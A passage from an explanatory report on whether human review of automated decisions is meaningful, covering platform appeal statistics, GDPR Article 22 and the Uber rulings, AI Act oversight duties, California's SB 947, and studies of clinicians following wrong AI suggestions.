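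More recent figures are higher. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' own reports that large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. These rates do not rank the companies by accuracy, because companies define complaints differently and reverse decisions for different reasons. For example, a shop that takes down product listings until sellers send a certificate will reverse many decisions for reasons that rarely apply to YouTube's videos.

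The selection problem is as serious here as in insurance. In the same six months, TikTok sent about 169 million notices of moderation decisions to the EU's public database and decided 15.4 million complaints, or about one complaint for every eleven notices. Some of the complaints may concern earlier decisions.

Even this rough ratio may be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms with the data they had sent to the database. All eight had problems with data quality and consistency, and TikTok's two sets of figures for moderation actions differed considerably. The researchers advise caution in using these data to compare platforms or draw large-scale conclusions.

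Very few disputes go further. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions to out-of-court bodies in the half-year, and those bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. That rate may be high in large part because many of the decisions involve no review of the content, so it may not mean that independent reviewers nearly always find platforms wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that the centre, one of the out-of-court bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform did not supply the content and the centre decided for the user by default. The centre examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them, so users won 88% of all cases if the defaults count as wins.

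A default decision may be worth little to the user who wins it, because the centre's decisions are not binding and it does not receive consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible requests about suspensions, but platforms supplied enough information for it to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in only about 35% of the cases it reviewed, though these may not be typical, since the platforms determined which cases it could see.

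The centre's overall rate also combines two kinds of complaint. It overturned 52% of the decisions to remove content that it reviewed, and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. In the second kind, the person appealing wants somebody else's post taken down. By being more lenient, a platform could make fewer wrongful removals but leave up more content that it should remove, so a single overturn rate is a poor guide to what it should change.

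### What people want from an appeal

An appeal can correct a mistake and make a person feel fairly treated, but it often does only one of these. Someone may lose and still accept that she had a proper hearing, or win by default and remain angry that nobody read her case.

*“At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants”* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment about unfavourable moderation decisions, which compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation, and the platform moderating content at all. Most of these objections don't fit on a form that covers only whether a post broke a rule.

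In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes for an algorithmic decision. The processes differed in who did the review, how they did it, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity and the chance to have someone fully understand their situation, but they also thought such a review was most likely to go their way.

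That last reason makes such ratings harder to use as evidence. If people think a process is fair partly because they expect to win, a lenient reviewer will seem fairer than a strict one even when the strict one is right. People may also prefer human review because of what they hope a human will do, but a hurried reviewer with a score on the screen may not do it.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study with 267 participants, Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues (2023) varied the features of a loan decision separately. Explanations improved people's views of the information they received, and the ability to contest the decision improved their views of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either. Participants' comments also showed that some of their wishes conflicted. More information could help them understand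 the decision or overwhelm them, and involving a human could slow the decision down. They wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances but also to treat everyone consistently.

This seems to conflict with both of the other studies. The settings differ, and people may find a right to appeal against a bank more credible than one against Facebook. The two findings on human involvement are easier to reconcile, because one concerns a person who oversees a system in general and the other a person who reopens a particular applicant's file and listens to her. Lyons and colleagues also had people compare procedures directly, which tends to bring out preferences that may have little influence when someone judges a single procedure. None of these experiments measured whether appeals corrected more mistakes.

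### Barriers to appealing

Many people do not know that they can appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among marketplace members, 34% believed they did. Lack of awareness can't fully explain why so few people appeal, because far fewer than 34% of denials lead to any appeal. Even among marketplace members who had appealed to their insurer and lost, external appeals amounted to only about 4% of upheld denials, KFF found.

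Waiting is another barrier. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case, which is a long time for someone who earns a living through a suspended account. The Digital Services Act also lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, nearly all by YouTube. Some of these users were presumably abusing the system, but YouTube also decides which complaints are unfounded, so a user who disagrees with it has reason to hesitate before complaining again.

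In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied how people with much less power followed up and contested decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Procedures existed in both places, but people faced serious obstacles in using them and often depended on intermediaries such as lawyers and non-profit staff. A language model might help someone write the appeal letter, but these intermediaries also stayed with people through a process that had no clear end. The researchers compare this support to "accompaniment" in global health, where health workers help patients through long illnesses and the social problems that come with them.

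This is a reason to doubt that low appeal rates mean people accept their denials. A family that needs housing may drop a strong case because the next step means another day off work. Karusala and colleagues conclude that the organisations making the decisions should take on more of the burden by preventing wrongful denials and helping people contest those that still occur.

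## When does the law accept that a human made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human is meaningfully involved in a decision. An employer whose software rejects job applicants therefore has a reason to have a recruiter click "confirm" on each rejection.

European regulators anticipated this in their guidelines on Article 22, which say that a deployer cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes the phrase. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a decision that depends mainly on an automated score also counts as an automated decision, even if a human takes it, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate.

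It is harder to tell when a human approves a system's output without really assessing it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. This alone doesn't prove that they failed to assess its ratings, since an officer may check a rating and agree with it. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

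### What counts as real involvement

Because a reviewer's agreement with the system is ambiguous, regulators look at the conditions in which she works. She must have the authority to change the result, and formal authority may not be enough. The AP imagines a company that handles insurance claims and tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A reviewer may also avoid overriding the system because she fears the consequences of being wrong.

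The reviewer must be competent to judge the case. In another of the AP's examples, a recruiter interviews an applicant and doubts his leadership qualities, but software has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The recruiter may start to distrust her own impression, because it is harder to justify than a number. To defend her judgment, she would need to know what the score measures and how often it is wrong.

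Under the guidelines, reviewers should also consider all the relevant facts, including those the software never had. If software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, a reviewer might see that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot look beyond the algorithm's data when other data is relevant. This may be the easiest condition for an outsider to check, because a deployer can show which records its reviewers could open.

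Reviewers also need enough time. One who gets through 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a file, let alone phone anyone. The GDPR sets no minimum review time, but the AP lists workload among the things an organisation must get right. The final version of its guidance, published in July 2025, also requires appropriate timing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated*.

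Human review should come before the decision takes effect. A later appeal is valuable, but it does not make the original decision a human one. The AP has applied this to software that selects people for investigation. According to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the AP concluded that such selection needs no special legislation if any consequences begin only after meaningful human intervention. But it may be difficult to say when the consequences begin, because the AP also notes that a request for more information can weigh heavily on the person who receives it.

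### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Uber had software with dozens of rules for detecting fraud by drivers. When Uber permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts, they sued in Amsterdam. Uber replied that humans had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that two members of its operational risk team made the final decisions and that its protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings.

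The district court accepted the human role in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that part of the ruling, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports. On 4 April 2023, the appeal judges held that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* quotes them as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff in Kraków had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there was also no example of the team contacting a driver after a provisional block and then deciding on the basis of the conversation.

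The court ruled on whether Uber had proved human involvement. It did not find that the employees in Kraków never looked at the files, and they may have looked carefully. But Uber, unlike the drivers, had the records and the staff, so it made sense to expect the evidence from Uber. A deployer that wants a court to accept its human review needs to record who the reviewers were, what they examined and how this affected the result.

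The court treated one of the four drivers differently because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the judges considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is imperfect evidence, since the interviewer can still simply follow the software's recommendation, but it gives the driver a chance to supply a fact that the software lacks.

The interview also meant that he got no explanation. The court ordered Uber to give the other three information about the logic of the decisions, but it held that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) objects that people also need explanations when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a human's decision. He hoped that a broader reading by Austria's data protection authority would prevail, but Austria's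 Supreme Administrative Court has since also limited the right to decisions covered by Article 22.

The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April order and awarded €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

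### The €825 million fine

A separate case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers. The CNIL's Dutch counterpart, the AP, took over the investigation because of Uber's Dutch headquarters. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

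In August 2026 the AP fined Uber another €824,990,000, this time for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 French complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or permanent deactivation if they persisted. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. According to the Board, Uber has since ended the violations.

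Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute suspensions. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the fullest account of its reply. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

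The 126 figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the practice affected. The AP also based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, as the GDPR allows, which explains how it can be so large for a modest number of drivers. Uber's point about brief suspensions is stronger. Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an hour's suspension affects a driver less than a month's. The AP stresses that drivers lost their income suddenly. If the courts agree that this effect is significant enough, a prompt human review after the suspension would come too late to take the decision outside Article 22.

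The fine gives little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do, because the AP found that there was no reviewer. The Amsterdam judgment is more useful on that question. Drivers are now using Article 22 to challenge decisions that a company would struggle to have people review individually. In a collective action described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaks the prohibition when its software sets the pay for each ride and assigns the ride to a driver.

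### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision, so a deployer cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties begin in December 2027.

Article 14 requires the provider of a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

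The article mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much. A provider might try to satisfy this with a paragraph in the manual. Reviewers who know about automation bias may still rely too much on the system, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure whether knowing about it helps them catch more of the system's mistakes.

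Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention time, but a hospital that gave its radiologists thirty seconds for each scan would struggle to show that it was supporting them. This division of responsibility is sensible because only the provider can add an override button, while protecting staff from punishment for using it is up to the deployer.

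The act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If each of them would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake, and the second may defer to the first if she knows his answer, so the real benefit is probably smaller. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

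### Britain's definition

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

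This resembles the SCHUFA test, but reliance on a profile is only one factor. If a lender's employee approves refusals that rest almost entirely on a credit score, that reliance counts towards treating the refusals as automated. The article does not mention the employee's authority, competence or time, although a court could consider them when interpreting "meaningful".

Whether a human made the decision now matters less in Britain than in the EU. Several of the drivers in the Amsterdam case worked in Britain, where a company can now generally automate such a deactivation. It must still provide the safeguards of Article 22C unless a human is meaningfully involved in the decision.

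### Dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to decide whether to discipline or dismiss employees. An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The statute does not define "primarily".

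The human can do this with the data that the system collected or used, or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The second "or" means that the reviewer can rely on the system's data alone. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a woman because her scanner is idle for 40 minutes a day. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds the 40 minutes and agrees. He has confirmed that the system added up correctly, but he has not learned that she spends those minutes training new colleagues. The statute allows him to ask her supervisor, who would have told him, but doesn't require it.

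When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, he promised "independent verification" (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The final text of the statute does not contain the word "independent" or set any standard for the reviewer's training, seniority or time.

It is stronger on what follows from the review. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. "Incomplete" could cover many cases, including an output that reports the 40 minutes without the reason for them. The review must also come before the employee hears of the decision, because the employer must then give her written notice that a human has reviewed it and corroborated the output. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

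In a lawsuit or administrative proceeding over these duties, an employer shown to have used an automated system for the decision must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. As in Amsterdam, the side with the records has to produce the evidence. Legislators removed workers' right to sue from the bill, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, so only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but a court can also award damages.

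Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and deleted most references to deactivation. California generally treats ride-hailing drivers as independent contractors, so the act probably does not protect them. In Europe, ride-hailing drivers brought the cases that did most to clarify the law.

### Recruitment in 2027

European data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment for 2027. Hiring raises a difficulty that the Uber cases did not, because a human can be closely involved in some decisions and absent from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 50 applications carefully, interviews ten people and hires one. She clearly made the decisions about those 50. If nobody opened the other 950 applications, the software seems to have rejected them.

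## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Doctors are closer than most people to the reviewer regulators have in mind, because they have the necessary training and authority and usually some evidence of their own. To test whether doctors catch a model's mistakes, researchers typically mix wrong advice with correct advice and count how often doctors follow the wrong advice.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

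Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports the experiment with 27 radiologists and a simulated AI product. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

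| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong, but almost none when they were right. The most experienced group had an average of more than 15 years in the job.

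These falls probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment compares wrong advice with correct advice, which presumably raised their scores. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, then correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. The experiment can't show the real split.

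The share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. If radiologists behaved the same way whatever the share e of wrong suggestions, the inexperienced group would rate (1 − e) × 79.7% + e × 19.8% of mammograms correctly, which is 61.7% if e is 30% and 76.7% if e is 5%. In practice, radiologists would probably check a more reliable system less carefully. So the study is good evidence that trained readers follow wrong suggestions, but it doesn't provide a rate that applies to a real clinic.

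A newer study includes the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool itself made the errors, although the test set had an unusual number of them, 28 in 60 cases.

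The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool misses when working without it, but only 39% when working with it. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time, which fits the errors of omission that earlier studies found with older detection software.

False alarms did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read without it. Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time, since the unaided round always came first. The contrast with misses still makes sense, because a false alarm gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject, which a miss does not. The researchers recommend that vendors concentrate on reducing misses.

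In one small experiment, having radiologists reach their own view before they saw the model's seems to have done very little to stop them following its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the experiment, in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan secretly shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category in a test with six breast radiologists and 200 examinations. When the radiologists saw an altered rating first, they followed it 36.1% of the time. When they saw it after making their own assessment, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one 33.9% of the time. Six people are too few to settle whether the order matters. Heat maps marking the areas that influenced the model roughly halved both rates, but image explanations did not protect the 457 clinicians in a larger experiment.

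### Written cases and language models

Language models can make a wrong diagnosis sound plausible, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls a "fluency trap". The trial it discusses, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

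Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

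Every physician had access to the model, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed a similar task after similar training. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Scores from the two trials aren't directly comparable, but with a gain that large, physicians could still do better with a model than without one even if it made quite a few mistakes.

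The model alone outscored the physicians using it by 11.5 points, so they must have passed over some good advice. The gap was larger in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A reviewer who rejects most of a model's suggestions will avoid many of its mistakes but lose most of the benefit. Results also differ by task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, access to GPT-4 did raise scores on questions about what to do next for a patient.

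The models in these trials are now much weaker than the best ones, so the results on benefit are probably out of date. The results on wrong advice should be less dated, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a way to help physicians spot such errors. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light calculated from the output of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

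That is a useful gain, but the traffic light pointed the physicians to the doubtful cases, so the result is little evidence of whether they would have found the errors unprompted. The traffic light would also be of little use when all the models make the same mistake, since it would presumably stay green. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

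### Following advice despite doubts

People who notice something wrong with a suggestion do not always reject it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases, with descriptions of the findings but no images. Each case came with an estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the estimates that residents saw were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

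Wrong estimates made little difference to the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They recommended the right next step in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was correct and 89.3% when it was wrong. For the ten residents at an earlier stage, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. On cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate made the cancer look less dangerous, although each percentage comes from only about 25 answers.

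Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced group's median fell from 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones, and the early group's fell from 4 to 3. So the less experienced residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, also found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly trusted themselves.

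A likely explanation is that people need a better answer of their own before they can reject a bad one. A dermatologist looking at a skin lesion usually has one, but a second-year resident may not. This would also help explain why the advanced residents did so much better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. The residents were reading a written description by someone who had already interpreted the image, and the estimates they had to reject were wildly wrong.

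Keeping models away from junior staff is not an obvious solution, because junior staff also stand to gain the most from using them. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the least experienced readers improved most with AI.

### A live assistant and a hidden control

In all the experiments with planted errors, some doctors would have made the same mistake without any advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant still ran in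 the background but was hidden from the doctors.

The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The difference in how often doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first could have been due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

No one planted errors in this study, but the cases were difficult, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Overreliance may not explain all of these matches, because misleading symptoms can lead a doctor and a model to the same wrong diagnosis. In the unassisted consultations, where the suggestion was hidden from the doctor, it was wrong in 47 cases, and the doctor made the same wrong diagnosis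 in 19 of them (40%).

The assistant might therefore account for about 17 points of difference, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The study is too small to show whether the doctors relied on the assistant too much. More importantly, it shows that the rate at which people agree with a model's errors overstates the model's influence on them, sometimes by a lot. Pesapane's 36.1% calls for the same caution, since some of the radiologists would have chosen the wrong category anyway.

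There are also reasons to doubt the size of the benefit. The doctors working alone could not look anything up, though they could in a real surgery, and one author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The researchers also report that the assistant helped greatly with hard cases and did slight harm with the easiest ones. But they counted a case as easy if unassisted doctors had done well on it, so chance alone would make the unassisted group look good on the easy cases and bad on the hard ones.

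### Evidence from clinics

If radiologists regularly overlooked the cancers that a tool missed, large screening trials should reveal some of the harm. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

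The trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which would include any that both the tool and the radiologist had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so there was no sign of an increase with AI. The trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the tool. They may have missed most of its mistakes, but if so, the extra cancers they found with its help offset the mistakes they missed.

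Results from real screening deserve more weight than the reading experiments, whether the experiments' results are encouraging or alarming. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit* describes an earlier generation of detection software. Reading experiments on specially prepared image sets found that it improved accuracy, and American regulators and insurers accepted it. Later evidence contradicted those experiments, but a decade afterwards, in 2016, more than 92% of American imaging facilities still used the software.

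A smaller trial in Copenhagen shows a difficulty that experiments with ready-made images leave out. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 people scanned the same five patients, each with a lump in her thyroid. Eight of the participants were medical students, three were junior doctors and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. They assessed each lump, chose an image for a program called S-Detect to analyse, and then assessed the lump again. The researchers worked out whether each assessment called for a biopsy and compared the result with the view of three experts.

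The advice made no difference overall. The participants were right about the biopsy 69.8% of the time before they saw the program's analysis and 69.3% afterwards. They changed their recommendation in only 11 of 90 cases, four times for the better and seven for the worse. Students and junior doctors made ten of the 11 changes. The trial had five patients, only one of whom had cancer, so it can't show how the program would perform in general.

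The program's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was using it, even with the same patients and machines. It recognised the one cancer in just 15% of the scans. The person holding the probe chooses the image the program analyses, so her mistakes can lead to errors in its output, and its agreement with her is then weak evidence that she was right. A radiologist reading a finished mammogram can't introduce errors this way, though the image may still be flawed.

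Field research also shows that doctors may make little use of a tool their hospital has installed. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement and gave no reason. Radiologists in one department routinely investigated these disagreements and took the tool's results into account in their final judgements. Those in the other two departments did not investigate them, and the tool's results had little influence on their decisions.

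Those two departments avoided automation bias, but only by giving up most of the tool's potential benefit. Their example also complicates the legal test for human involvement. Judges in Amsterdam wanted proof that Uber's staff did more than confirm the software's findings. Frequent disagreement with the software would look like such proof, but a reviewer can disagree with a system either because she examined its output closely or because she never took it seriously.

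### Does using AI erode the skill to check it?

In most of these experiments, more experienced people were harder to mislead. If working with a model makes doctors lose some of their skill, or keeps them from acquiring it, they may become worse at reviewing the model the longer they use it.

The main evidence on whether using AI weakens clinicians' own skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after clinics began using it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

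van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, presents this as the first real-world documentation of AI making clinicians less skilled, and warns that psychologists could suffer the same decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* is more careful. It treats a result from a single before-and-after comparison as a reason to investigate further, not as an established effect.

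The fall in adenoma detection may have causes other than AI. The two sets of colonoscopies took place at different times, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once a clinic has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may also differ from those they examine with it. Comparing these clinics with others that did not adopt AI over the same months would help rule out some of these explanations.

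Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing boxes around suspicious growths might search less attentively without them, then recover after a few weeks. A lasting loss of the ability to recognise adenomas would be much more serious. The figures also cover only colonoscopies done without AI, so they don't measure whether doctors became worse at catching what the software misses.

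Detection software also has a benefit to weigh against the possible loss of skill. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always has working software might reasonably accept some decline in unaided skill in return. The risk would be greater if the software often failed, or if the clinic relied mainly on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

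The worry about trainees is that they may never develop the skill in the first place. Van Zyl describes how interns might adopt a system's diagnosis without examining the patient thoroughly. This could matter, because in Dusunceli Atman's study, residents who had finished their breast rotation resisted nearly all the wrong estimates, while the others followed many of them. But the two groups also differed in years of training, and the study did not test whether learning with AI would have made residents less resistant.

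Researchers could test this by randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without a model and later giving both groups cases that the model gets wrong. Hospitals can monitor their own doctors without waiting for such a trial, by having them regularly read some cases without the model and comparing the results with their assisted work, much as *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends. This would take some reading time, and patients would need a second, assisted reading if the model is known to find cancers that doctors miss.

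## Do judges, caseworkers and other officials correct the algorithm?

It is difficult to tell whether officials correct an algorithm's mistakes or add new ones. They mostly use algorithms to predict what people will do, and their own decisions then change what happens and what anyone can observe. A radiologist can use a biopsy to check whether she was right about a lump, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have turned up for his trial.

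### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. If the score was low enough, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, but judges had the final say, as in the Loomis case. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how judges responded to these recommendations.

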